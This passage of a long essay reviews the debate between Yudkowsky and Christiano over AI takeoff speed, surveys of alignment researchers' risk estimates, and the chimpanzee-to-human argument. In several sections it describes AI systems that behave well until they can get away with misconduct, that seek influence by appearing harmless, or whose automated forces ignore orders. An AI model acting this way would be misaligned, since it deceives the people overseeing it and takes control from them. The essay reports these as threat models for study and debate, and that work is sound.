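He thought much of the waiting was for permission. He believed that regulation accounted for most of the cost of aeroplanes and medical technology, and that laws kept people from building enough houses. An AI that could build houses cheaply would run into the same laws, and flawless machine translation would not remove the other barriers to trade and migration. By his account, the economy now rejects small improvements and rewards only those clever enough to get around bureaucracy. Making e-gold, an earlier digital currency,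 work 10% better would have achieved nothing because it was illegal, so somebody had to invent Bitcoin.

Slow adoption adds to the delay. Yudkowsky expected the first AGI to be a research prototype, well ahead of any product on sale. Companies might not yet have adopted the weaker versions before it, or those might not have been useful enough to adopt.

Yudkowsky allowed for exceptions. He thought AI companions could become a hundred-billion-dollar industry because regulators had little control over them. He also described a way Christiano's four-year doubling could happen. Somebody might use fairly crude AI on Twitter to persuade voters in a few rich countries to open their borders and permit more housing. He did not expect this, but granted that it could double output before anybody built an AGI.

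Christiano found the argument about regulation implausible for the world as a whole. AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and everything that goes into a data centre. Some governments would obstruct this, but surely not all. AI companies could also reach a few hundred billion dollars in annual revenue, mostly by taking over research and development that technology companies already pay for. He imagined Google and its peers growing to 10–20% of the American economy, which would not require every hospital and building firm to adopt AI.

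He also thought that if somebody could end the world with a system that came out of nowhere, then products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes come out of nowhere too. By the end of the evening, he concluded that Yudkowsky did not predict such products, partly because Yudkowsky expected regulation and general sluggishness to hold them back. This made their disagreement much harder to test, since money was the most obvious measure of whether a new system mattered.

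Regulation is a good reason to expect AI to have a delayed effect on medicine or housing, but a much weaker reason to expect no visible effect on output anywhere. To reach that second conclusion, Yudkowsky must also assume that the time between very useful AI and lethal AI is short. If it lasted ten years, some large country would probably let its companies build the robots and factories. If it lasted six months, output would stay on trend even without regulation, because people need time to build things.

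Yudkowsky agreed that 10% growth in world output in a year, clearly caused by AI, would look much more like Christiano's predicted future than his own. No equally simple result would favour Yudkowsky, because Christiano also expected ordinary growth until fairly late in the process. The growth of world output up to 2026 therefore does little to show which of them is right.

About a week after the first exchange, Christiano and colleagues discussed the possibility that an AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, before world output accelerated. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that the proof would come before sustained world output growth of 7% a year. Yudkowsky was fairly confident that such growth would not come before the end of the world, but much less confident about the proof. He put the chance of a proof before the end at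 about 40% if the end came within five years, and 65% if it took a good deal longer.

The proof came first, before sustained world growth of 7% a year had begun. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 after finding it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). It was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Since Yudkowsky mostly ruled out the growth, his figures imply roughly a 40–65% chance of this order of events, or 1.2 to 2 times Christiano's 33%. This ratio is only weak evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. Christiano had said at the time that such a proof would not surprise him greatly. He had also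 given odds on an automated proof, whereas Alpöge guided the approach until near the end, according to Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

### Whether smoothness is a fair default

Yudkowsky objected more broadly to how Christiano argued. To him, the essay read like a long filibuster. It treated smooth change as the default, listed arguments for a sudden change, found a way each might fail, and returned to the default. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine an essay that instead assumed an abrupt takeoff and picked holes in the arguments for a gradual one. He thought it would look as convincing as Christiano's essay while proving just as little.

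Yudkowsky also said that Christiano's essay contained no concrete example of how the forecast could play out. The forecast requires an AI general enough to double the world economy over four years, but not general enough to build a much better AI in that time. Yudkowsky asked what kind of AI this would be, and why nobody would manage to put together a fully human-level system while the economy was doubling.

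The charge that Christiano simply assumed smoothness is too strong. He had argued on economic grounds that investors would pay for a weaker system as soon as it was worth having, and he had asked people who expected an abrupt takeoff for their best historical examples. But the complaint about concreteness is fair, because he wrote very little in the essay about what the intermediate AI systems would be like or who would use them.

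The next day, Yudkowsky challenged the economic reason. He thought it left no room for what the investor Peter Thiel calls secrets, important things that people could find out but that few yet know. If the path to AGI contained a secret, one company might spend $1 billion on it before anybody else had spent $100 million. Christiano's forecast seemed to him to require that everyone already knew the right path and had invested in it as soon as it was profitable. He compared this to a fictional world he had invented, in which mRNA vaccine factories stand ready before a pandemic because somebody has worked out that they would be profitable. In the real world, he said, new technologies very often come from places where few people were investing, even within large fields.

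Yudkowsky did not rule out that AGI would come from a well-explored line of work, through many small improvements like those in computer chips, but he wanted Christiano to argue for this. He also noted that even in chip-making, where companies invest billions, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had a lead over all its competitors.

One reader of the transcript thought Yudkowsky had described the gradual view as more extreme than it is. The reader argued that a gradual takeoff can include many secrets, each worth perhaps a billion dollars and discovered by a different company. It rules out only a single enormous secret that takes the world from ordinary growth to something unrecognizable. This seems right, and it means the dispute is about how large the secrets are rather than whether they exist.

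Christiano gave his own answer on 23 September, in a conversation with Ngo and colleagues. He relied on his earlier point that large returns attract many people, and on what he considered a strong empirical regularity, that it usually takes a lot of work to make something valuable. Either would make sudden large effects rare. Yudkowsky agreed that valuable things often take a lot of work, but said that Christiano's argument also required AGI to cost something like $100 billion, several parties to invest $10 billion first, and that $10 billion to buy a large part of the benefit.

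Shulman had made a related argument the day before. He said that AI that helps to improve AI could by itself produce wildly accelerating progress, without any single great discovery. Expecting an unprecedented leap in algorithms at just that moment would add a second unlikely event, which he called a "separate, additional miracle". Yudkowsky had accused Christiano of the same fault, saying that anyone who forecast that AI would transform the economy before it became much more general was asking for "a specific miracle".

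Bensinger doubted that the history of other technologies was relevant at all, because the physics of brains doesn't depend on how much impact the first steam engine or telescope had. General intelligence has already taken over the world once, in humans, and he thought this mattered far more than any list of inventions. He compared worrying about the base rate for technology in general to standing in a bookshop and doubting that it has your book because most shops don't sell books.

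Shah defended the use of base rates, but only as a starting point. If one technology in 20 has a sudden, very large effect, a forecaster who knows nothing else about a new technology should start at about 5% and adjust when there is a specific reason to. There was a good reason to adjust for nuclear bombs, because they relied on entirely new physics. Shah saw nothing comparable in AI. As far as he could tell, AGI might just be ordinary AI scaled up, and he asked why anyone should expect something special to happen at that point.

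Shah's position is the most reasonable one here. History can't show that AI will be gradual, but it puts the burden on Yudkowsky to explain what makes general intelligence so different. Yudkowsky thought human evolution had already shown the difference, because a modest change to an ape's brain was enough to produce a species that builds nuclear plants. If he is right, anyone who starts at 5% should soon revise that estimate.

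### Why a gradual phase would not save anyone

Yudkowsky several times granted Christiano a scenario but dismissed its importance. For example, he responded "SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES" to the possibility that a company would sell a superhuman translator for six months and make a lot of money.

Yudkowsky did not expect people to use the extra time well. Christiano had written that by the time incredibly powerful AI appeared, everyone would probably be freaking out already. Yudkowsky pointed to Covid, which came in fairly predictable waves and alarmed nearly everybody. Governments still let regulators work at their usual pace and did not rush to build more vaccine factories once the rich countries had most of their doses. He thought Christiano was imagining a public that would react to AI as people in his own circle would.

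Yudkowsky thought the early signs might even look encouraging. An AI that partly understood its situation would avoid doing things its operators would notice and dislike, so they would probably conclude that it was a good AI. If the operators did recognize the danger and stopped to fix it, he expected them to fail and somebody else to go ahead.

Yudkowsky thought better cooperation would not solve this. In another discussion that autumn, he said that a handful of cooperating projects, or even a handful of major governments unwilling to start nuclear wars over it, could not stop others from building AGI "3 months or 2 years later". A careful company might therefore gain a little time, but it would need a way to stop everyone else from building AGI too.

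A reader objected that Yudkowsky had confused how quickly AI would come to dominate the world, which was the subject of Christiano's essay, with whether people would survive. The objection is correct, but Yudkowsky's answer still explains why he cared so little about the shape of the output curve. Christiano told Yudkowsky that he cared a lot about the last six months before the end, and thought that most things would be clearer by then. How useful that time is depends mainly on whether safety methods that work on weaker systems also work on stronger ones. In the conversation that ended the series, Yudkowsky and Shah discussed why an AI's good behaviour may carry over to new situations less readily than its abilities do.

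His best-known statement since then is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Soares, published on 16 September 2025. MIRI presented it as an attempt to warn as many people as possible about superintelligent AI. The warning in the title does not depend on how fast the economy grows beforehand or which company builds superintelligence first. A reader could expect a gradual takeoff and still accept the warning, provided they think the lessons researchers learn from weaker AI will fail once an AI is strong enough to kill everyone.

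## What alignment researchers thought in 2020 and 2021

By the time Yudkowsky answered *Takeoff speeds*, many alignment researchers worried about catastrophes that could happen without an abrupt takeoff. Two surveys, from August 2020 and May 2021, give some idea of how common these worries were. Neither included a direct question about takeoff speed, so they are only indirect evidence of how many researchers still shared Yudkowsky's view.

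### Catastrophe without a sudden jump

Christiano wrote the best-known account of such a catastrophe, *What failure looks like*, in 2019. It describes, in two parts, how failure could unfold in a world that already uses AI widely. Christiano thought failure would probably not match the stereotype, in which a powerful and malicious AI surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.

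The first part is about goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep whichever works. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is harder, because there is no quick way to tell whether the help was any good. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expected it to help much more with the first kind of task than with the second. Companies would raise their profits, eventually mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces would reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures.

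For a while, people would notice these problems and choose better measures. As the system grew more complex, they would have to hand that job to AI too, and the AI doing it would again pursue something measurable. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. People would be getting richer, so well-informed observers could disagree about whether anything was wrong, and there might never be a moment when everybody agreed that something was. In the end, human values would be one of many influences on the future and not a very strong one.

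The second part is about AI systems that seek influence. Training favours systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence has a good reason to perform well. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. Influence is useful for many different goals, few of which match the intended one. But training changes a system gradually, so it may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is clever enough to benefit from scheming. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

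Christiano argued that testing may not solve the problem of influence-seeking systems, because if people give more power to systems that seem nice, then seeming nice becomes the best way to gain power. Such systems would therefore do useful work and look harmless, apart from occasional disasters, such as an automated company that runs off with the money. Eventually people would depend on automation so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures, and the survivors would be unable to get rid of the systems responsible. Christiano also described a version with no visible catastrophe, in which military leaders one day find that their automated forces ignore an order.

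The second part of Christiano's story ends suddenly even though AI's abilities have grown gradually. Yudkowsky relied on a similar mechanism in 2021, when he argued that an AI would behave well until it could get away with something its operators would object to. The main difference is that the people in Christiano's story have lived with widespread AI for years and have seen some of it fail. That experience may not help them enough, because, as Christiano noted, people who are good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them into action.

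Christiano still considered a fast takeoff an important risk factor. He thought a fast enough takeoff would look more like the stereotypical AI catastrophe, with the same basic problems arising inside one AI lab instead of across the world. But he thought the overall danger was fairly low. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he guessed that failure to align AI made the future about 10% worse in expectation, though he said that he had made the number up and that it should be higher if AI came soon.

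Rohin Shah thought people might fail to correct bad behaviour even while AI systems were still weak. Early misalignment might be easy to see but hard to fix, and companies might keep using such systems because they were "aligned enough" to be useful. He still expected people to handle the problem if it arose, mostly out of general faith in humanity, but admitted that nobody had a good concrete account of how. Another reader was confident that a takeoff lasting 200 years would be slow enough, but grew less confident the faster the takeoff. They imagined decades of worsening accidents, with bitter political arguments after each one, and some countries banning AGI research while others sped it up.

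### Doubts about the older arguments

While Christiano was describing other routes to catastrophe, several researchers were examining how sound the original argument was. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Tom Adamczewski identified three claims in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that depended on an abrupt jump in capabilities. The first was that one system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which requires it to be far ahead of every other AI. The second was that people could not solve alignment by trial and error. The third was that an AI would probably make a "treacherous turn", behaving well while it was weak and turning on people once it was strong enough. If progress were gradual, people would presumably see weaker systems try to deceive them and fail.

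Adamczewski did the work at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed. He found that Christiano and Grace had dropped the assumption of a jump but still treated misalignment as the source of the danger, while other people worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that wears away human values. These newer arguments didn't need an abrupt takeoff, but that alone did not make them stronger, and they were generally less detailed than Bostrom's.

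Ben Garfinkel, also of FHI, had raised similar doubts with an audience of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and who provided much of the field's money and staff. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, said the published case for a civilization-ending AI accident still consisted mostly of *Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky's essays and a handful of shorter pieces. Much of it predated the rise of deep learning. In the usual story, a single system makes a massive jump in capability, its designers give it a simple goal, and it pursues that goal in a way they never intended.

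Garfinkel saw three problems with this story. He didn't think it was clear that anyone should expect such a jump, and referred his listeners to Christiano and Grace. He also thought the story had the order of events backwards, because machine learning researchers usually begin by choosing a goal or some form of feedback, and the system becomes more capable as it learns from this. Finally, the story relies on human preferences being too subtle to write down, but researchers had already trained systems to recognize faces and fly helicopters, which nobody can write exact rules for either.

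The third point is weaker than it looks. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Ngo (2019) separated the problem of describing what people want from the problem of building an agent that tries to do it. Evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, but humans ended up with goals very different from spreading their genes. Similarly, a network trained on a finite set of examples may generalize from them in ways no human would. An AI could therefore recognize what people want as reliably as it recognizes faces without pursuing it. Ngo credited Nate Soares of MIRI with explaining the importance of the second problem to him. That problem doesn't depend on a jump in capabilities, so Garfinkel's first objection doesn't apply to it either.

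Ngo wrote the essay after a conference on beneficial AGI, where he was struck by how varied people's reasons for working on AI safety were. He counted six:

- An AI that maximizes the wrong goal will seize control, after improving too fast for anyone to correct it.
- Nobody knows how to make an AI pursue the goal they intend.
- AI systems that run most of the economy will gradually push human values aside.
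- No human, however well-meaning, can safely hold absolute power over the long term.
- People may misuse AI or fail to control what they build with it.
- AI will have enormous effects of some kind, so it is worth trying to steer them.

Only the first requires something close to an abrupt takeoff. Ngo described it as the main thesis of Yudkowsky and Bostrom when they founded the field.

Garfinkel and Ngo were both uneasy about how the reasons had multiplied. Garfinkel warned of "justification drift", in which a community stays just as interested in a cause while its reasons change, and he thought this could be a sign of motivated reasoning. Ngo agreed that it was a warning sign, but a weak one, and borrowed a comparison from the researcher Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built nuclear weapons, people could have feared deliberate use, accidental use, a runaway chain reaction or political instability.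 They would have been right to worry, even though they disagreed about why and some of their reasons now seem silly. Ngo later decided that his first three arguments, and one version of the sixth, were aspects of a single argument about people creating a second and more intelligent species, so by that count the field's reasons had changed less than he had first thought.

Ngo also offered an impression of opinion on takeoff itself. In the comments on *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, he wrote that a larger share of safety researchers seemed to expect a slow takeoff than before, and that people talked less about recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI, so that each gain helps to produce the next). He warned that he was new to the field and might be wrong. He suggested three possible causes:

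- New people had joined because of the old arguments and then come to disagree with them.
- Some of the original proponents had changed their minds.
- Critics had misread the original arguments, or their proponents had overstated parts of them, so that only the emphasis had changed.

Wei Dai, who had taken part in the early discussions, thought the changes were real and more than a matter of emphasis, but no greater than one should expect in a field working on a real problem. Another commenter thought that successes in narrow AI had made self-improvement less necessary to the argument. If an AI needs five abilities to take over the world instead of 500, people might build all five directly, and the argument doesn't have to assume that the AI will develop missing abilities itself. On this view, someone could stop talking about self-improvement and still be just as worried.

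Garfinkel developed his criticisms in a podcast interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, a month before the first survey. One listener recalled putting the chance of a takeoff lasting less than six months this century at about 50% after reading *Superintelligence*, 10–30% just before hearing Garfinkel, and 5–20% afterwards. This is only one person's recollection, but it shows that someone could lose most of their confidence in an abrupt takeoff and still think it likely enough to prepare for. Garfinkel also argued that if people had taken years to notice problems with the old arguments, they should worry about how well they were judging the new ones, which applies to both sides of the dispute.

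### The survey of August 2020

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) investigated which of these dangers researchers thought most likely. In August 2020, they wrote to 135 people at leading AI safety and governance organizations, along with some independent researchers, and received 75 replies. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of each of five scenarios and of "other scenarios".

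| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, and the future contains very little of what people value |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 | Developers accidentally train several AIs to seek influence, and people go extinct or permanently lose all influence over the future |
| "What failure looks like", part 1 | AIs pursue easily measured goals, and people permanently lose some influence over the future |
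| War | Humans fight a catastrophic war that would not have happened without advances in AI |
| Misuse | Somebody deliberately uses AI in a way that causes the catastrophe, outside such a war |

The median estimate for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%, so no single account of catastrophe had the support of the field. Some respondents described these other scenarios in comments, most of which had never appeared in public. Clarke and colleagues pointed out that the "Superintelligence" scenario had been examined far more closely than the rest, yet researchers on the whole gave it about the same probability.

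Respondents disagreed a lot, even though the medians were similar. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10% or less. Answers differed from the mean by an average of 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. The average would have been about 28 if respondents had split evenly into six camps, each completely certain of a different option, so they were well short of complete polarization, though still far from agreement. They were also unsure of their own answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (odds as certain as those of a fair die).

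Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a slight tendency for people to worry most about problems in their own field. People in government and policy gave more weight to war and misuse, and people in technical work gave more weight to alignment failures. The differences seem to have been around 10% versus 15%, too small to explain most of the disagreement.

For the "Superintelligence" scenario, a quarter of respondents answered 5% or less, and a quarter answered 20% or more. These answers can differ from the respondents' estimates of the chance of an abrupt takeoff. For example, a researcher might give the scenario 12%, believe that every catastrophe after an abrupt takeoff would fit it, and consider an abrupt takeoff twice as likely to end in catastrophe as a gradual one. That researcher would have to put the chance of an abrupt takeoff at only about 6%.

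But the second assumption is doubtful, because the "Superintelligence" scenario requires a single hostile AI as well as an abrupt takeoff. If several AIs seized control within a week, the catastrophe would fit part 2 of Christiano's story better. If a government acted first and used its AI to crush everyone else, it would count as misuse. So someone could expect an abrupt takeoff and still assign the "Superintelligence" scenario a low probability.

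Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. This is the result most relevant to the takeoff dispute, but Clarke and colleagues cautioned that these respondents may have come to think other catastrophes were more likely to happen first, without finding a fast takeoff any less plausible.

This caution matters because the estimates are shares of the total risk. Suppose a researcher gave a 10% chance to a "Superintelligence" catastrophe and another 10% to all other AI catastrophes, so the scenario made up half of the risk. If the researcher then learned about new dangers that added 20 percentage points, the scenario's share would fall to a quarter, even though the researcher still gave it a 10% chance. Something like this could easily have happened, since most of the other scenarios had become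 prominent only in the previous four years or so.

Even so, the 69% helps answer the question Ngo had raised. Respondents were describing their own views, so if they remembered their first year accurately, many individuals had changed their estimates, and newcomers replacing older researchers can't be the whole explanation. Some movement in this direction is also to be expected, because people often join the field after reading an unusually persuasive argument and so are likely to start with unusually high estimates.

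### Bensinger's survey of May 2021

Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who later edited the MIRI conversations, ran a much shorter survey in May 2021. He sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 of them replied. They came mainly from MIRI, OpenAI, FHI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and Open Philanthropy. He also sent the survey to DeepMind, but no respondent gave it as an affiliation.

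He first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did not do enough technical safety research. For comparison, he suggested imagining ten thousand of the best researchers working together for 200 years before AGI arrived. He then asked how likely the same loss was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

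Many respondents gave a higher answer to the second question because research alone might not prevent the loss. Even if someone solved the technical problem, the company building AGI might ignore the solution, or safe systems might be too slow to compete. One person answered 20% to the first question and 90% to the second because they thought technical research was necessary but far from sufficient.

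The most pessimistic respondents were from Bensinger's own organization, MIRI. Their answers to the second question had a median of 70% and a mean of 80%, compared with a median of 26% and a mean of about 28% among respondents who named a different employer. Only five people from MIRI responded, but the gap is so large that it probably reflects a real difference. One forum user who tried to forecast the results guessed too low overall, but correctly predicted that people at MIRI would give much higher numbers than the rest.

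In 2017, after discussing it with a researcher outside MIRI, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, OpenAI and DeepMind would put the chance of a disaster from unsolved technical safety problems above 10%. The first question in his survey was fairly close to this claim. Of the 19 technical and strategy researchers who named one of these organizations, 11 (58%) gave an answer above 10%. Among technical researchers alone, 10 of 15 (67%) did.

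The samples are small, and chance could explain the result for technical researchers, but it is a poor explanation for the whole group. If the true share were 80%, a random sample of 15 would include 10 or fewer such people about 16% of the time, and a random sample of 19 would include 11 or fewer about 2% of the time. Bensinger, who was at the centre of the field, had apparently overestimated how many of his colleagues shared his concern. He thought the result at least partly reflected changes in the field since 2017, but also said that it cast doubt on his original claim and that he should have hedged it more.

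AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports a similar misjudgment among other alignment researchers, who generally did not expect AGI within five years but wrongly believed that the rest of their community did. The founder's views can therefore seem more common than they are, even to people in the field.

### Why the risk figures differ

Clarke and colleagues had also asked for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. They left the result out of their summary of the survey, but it became public in a discussion of Bensinger's results. The estimates from the two surveys were quite different.

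| | August 2020 survey | May 2021 survey, second question |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 75 of 135 | 44 of about 117 |
| What counted | Any existential catastrophe due to AI, including war and misuse | A drastic loss of value because AI did not do what its deployers intended |
| How people answered | By choosing from a list of percentages | By entering any probability |
| MIRI staff, among those who named an employer | 1 of 43 | 5 of 27 |
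| Median | 10% | 30% |
| Mean | 23% | about 40% |

The difference is odd, because the 2020 question covered more kinds of catastrophe and should have produced the higher number. Individual answers to the 2020 question ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

The larger share of MIRI staff in Bensinger's survey explains some of the gap, but not most of it. His median was still 26% without them and the people who named no employer. The surveys also recruited different people. Unlike Bensinger, Clarke and colleagues did not include OpenAI or DeepMind, and they wrote to more small organizations and more people in governance. They also tried to restrict their survey to people who had taken the time to form their own views on existential risk, while Bensinger wanted anyone who had done a lot of work on long-term AI.

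The wording probably also affected the answers. Bensinger asked about a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, without saying how much less. One respondent pointed out that this could describe either the destruction of the world or a wonderful future that might have been far better, and gave 20% as a compromise between the two readings. In the 2020 survey, by contrast, some people may have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean only extinction, although the survey defined it more broadly.

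Bensinger thought the list of percentages might have lowered the 2020 answers. It began at 0.0001% and offered fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%, which could have suggested to respondents that low answers were normal. His own survey might have raised answers, because some respondents had followed a public argument in which he defended high estimates and knew that he worked at MIRI.

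People may also give lower numbers than they believe to avoid sounding alarmist. One respondent to the 2020 survey later recalled feeling uneasy about answering 65% when respected colleagues would probably say 10%. The respondent gave the honest number anyway, but others may not have.

Nobody tested these explanations separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed. A typical researcher outside MIRI probably put the risk between 10% and 30%, but the exact number depended a good deal on who was asking and how.

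### How far the field followed Yudkowsky

The surveys are fairly strong evidence that by 2020 most alignment researchers did not simply defer to Yudkowsky about how AI would cause a catastrophe or how likely one was. Most respondents did not favour the "Superintelligence" scenario, their estimates were far from those of MIRI's staff, and they often changed their minds.

There is only indirect evidence of what researchers thought about takeoff speed: the low estimates for one scenario that includes a fast takeoff, the 69% who had lowered their estimates, and the impressions of people like Ngo. This evidence suggests that support for the abrupt view had fallen, but not by how much. A researcher could also have rejected Yudkowsky's pessimism, for instance because they expected alignment to be easy, and still expected an abrupt takeoff.

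The surveys also do not rule out that respondents deferred to others on a more basic question, how much to worry about misaligned AI taking control. The median respondent in 2020 gave a combined 50% to the three scenarios in which this happens. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had made the concern prominent, and everyone in the survey had chosen to work in a field that grew up around it. Garfinkel had warned that such a community could expect little correction from outside, because sceptical AI researchers rarely took the time to read its arguments and answer them in detail.

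Researchers may have deferred to other people instead. Two of the five scenarios came from a single blog post by Christiano, but respondents gave them no more weight than the others, so he hadn't simply replaced Yudkowsky as the person everyone agreed with. One reader of Bensinger's results suggested that a better test would ask people for two estimates, one based only on their own reasoning and one that also considered what others believed. The difference would have shown how much people deferred, but neither survey measured it.

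Later surveys do not settle the question either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) covered 111 AI experts, but they included academics and people in industry as well as safety researchers. The closest comparison is from February 2026, when 59 people attending a summit on existential security answered the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Their median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033.

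Their estimate of the risk is well above the 2020 median and a little below Bensinger's, so whether researchers had become more worried depends on which earlier survey one uses. The respondents were also an unusual group. One commenter objected that the organizers had invited them partly because they shared a set of views, and had given them memos urging the field to prioritize the danger of people using AI to seize power. The commenter guessed that the respondents represented about 30% of the thinking on AI safety and existential risk.

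## The chimpanzee-to-human leap as evidence

The example that matters most in the dispute is the evolution of human intelligence. Yudkowsky returned to it throughout his comments on *Takeoff speeds*. Christiano considered it the best argument for an abrupt takeoff, though he still found it weak. It has four steps:

1. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, with similar genes and with brains built to the same general plan.
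2. Humans have vastly more power over the world. They build nuclear plants and fly to the Moon, while wild chimpanzees survive only where humans let them.
3. A small change in the design of a brain can therefore make an enormous difference to what its owners can do.
4. The same may be true of AI, so a slightly better system could be far more powerful than the one before it.

Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor roughly six or seven million years ago. Where their genomes line up, they differ at a little over 1% of single-letter positions, or some 35 million letters, and the human brain is about three times as large as the chimpanzee's. These differences are small compared with the difference in power between the two species, but they aren't trivial.

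Christiano agreed that the leap would be a serious problem for his view if evolution had been selecting mainly for technological ability. The leap would then suggest that tripling an AI's computing power and adjusting the AI slightly could make it radically more powerful. He denied that evolution had been selecting mainly for that ability.

### What evolution was selecting for

Chimpanzees do not survive by doing science or by building on one another's discoveries. The skills that made humans powerful overlap only partly with the ones that help a chimpanzee leave offspring, so evolution may have missed simple improvements for millions of years. Evolution also can't plan ahead. It favours individuals whose own offspring do well, but sharing useful knowledge mostly benefits others.

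Christiano concluded that progress can be smooth in whatever a process is selecting for and very sudden in everything else. He expected the usefulness of AI systems to grow smoothly because developers will select for it. He thought the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee would look nothing like a real one, and that it would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage if somebody had introduced it in 2018.

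AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* discusses the same argument under the name "hominid variation" and gives much the same reply. It adds that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, and that humans may not have been disproportionately better at this than earlier hominids. If so, someone aiming for human-like success could probably build a somewhat worse human-like mind with a chimpanzee-sized brain.

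In his September 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky answered that the leap is informative whatever evolution was selecting for. Building a nuclear plant requires physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that no animal ever needed and evolution never trained humans to do. Evolution selected human ancestors for things like chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains could also do all the rest. He concluded that there must be possible minds for which a small change adds many abilities at once: "There are in fact ways to eat whole swaths of domains at once."

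Yudkowsky conceded that the path to general ability should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for it, and he found it very plausible that AI would first become general while still weaker than a human. But he thought Christiano had only shown that circumstances were different. In an earlier paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky had tried to work out what human evolution implies about how much each improvement to a mind increases its ability. He wanted Christiano to say what that relationship was and how it would change with human developers in charge.

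Christiano's reply doesn't rule out abrupt jumps in AI's usefulness, but it implies that they could come earlier. Suppose that an AI's general competence grows slowly from 1 to 100, and that a simple trick for building on other people's knowledge multiplies its usefulness by 50. If nobody adds the trick until competence has reached 100, usefulness jumps from 100 to 5,000. If developers add it when competence is only 2, usefulness jumps from 2 to 100 and then climbs gradually to 5,000. The jump is fiftyfold either way, but the early one happens while AI is too weak for it to matter much.

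Christiano's reply therefore works if developers find such tricks early and the tricks already help weak systems. In 2020, Ngo examined both conditions in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. Researchers had neglected neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert's influential book *Perceptrons* criticized them. Ngo also doubted that anyone would have predicted huge gains from cultural learning in chimpanzees before seeing an example of it.

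He thought developers might even repeat evolution's mistake, because they cannot select for usefulness directly either. They train a system on something they can measure, such as how well it predicts text, and hope it also learns the skills they want. OpenAI built its language model GPT-3 this way. If somebody builds AGI this way too, developers' desire for useful systems does less to prevent jumps than Christiano supposed.

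A commenter pointed out that if Christiano needs both conditions to hold, Ngo's figures give him only a 15% chance of being right, and asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards the abrupt view. Ngo answered that his post was a reply to a reply to one piece of support for the original claim, and that each step away from that claim made it less certain that the argument was still about the right thing. Another commenter objected that Christiano doesn't need developers to be cleverer than evolution, only to keep judging AI systems by how useful they are. This is a fair defence if developers can judge usefulness well enough while the systems are still weak.

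Ngo also proposed a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys for progress towards a technological civilization, always keeping the ones that seem furthest along. On Christiano's view, the monkeys' progress would be much more continuous than human history was. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking it would be about as abrupt as human history was. Nobody can run the experiment, but there is evidence about how human brains differ from other brains and what effects the differences have.

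### Bigger brains or better ones

The argument AI Impacts calls "brain scaling" holds that humans may be mainly apes with larger brains. The AI counterpart of a larger brain is more computing hardware, so if brain size explains most of the evolutionary leap, developers might get disproportionately better systems just by using more hardware. AI Impacts replies that if hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, people would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time AI came near human level. A jump would require the opportunity to appear suddenly, for instance through a new algorithm that made good use of hardware people already had.

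On 21 September 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed whether brain size was the main difference between humans and chimpanzees. Christiano guessed that it was, together with changes much like those already under way in other primates. Yudkowsky thought this was hard to reconcile with elephants, whose brains are three to four times as heavy as ours. He argued that a large animal can support extra brain tissue with a smaller share of its food, so if intelligence came mostly from size, elephants should have reached human-level intelligence before humans, and large dinosaurs long before either. He concluded that hominids must have had better algorithms, which made additional brain tissue worth the food it required.

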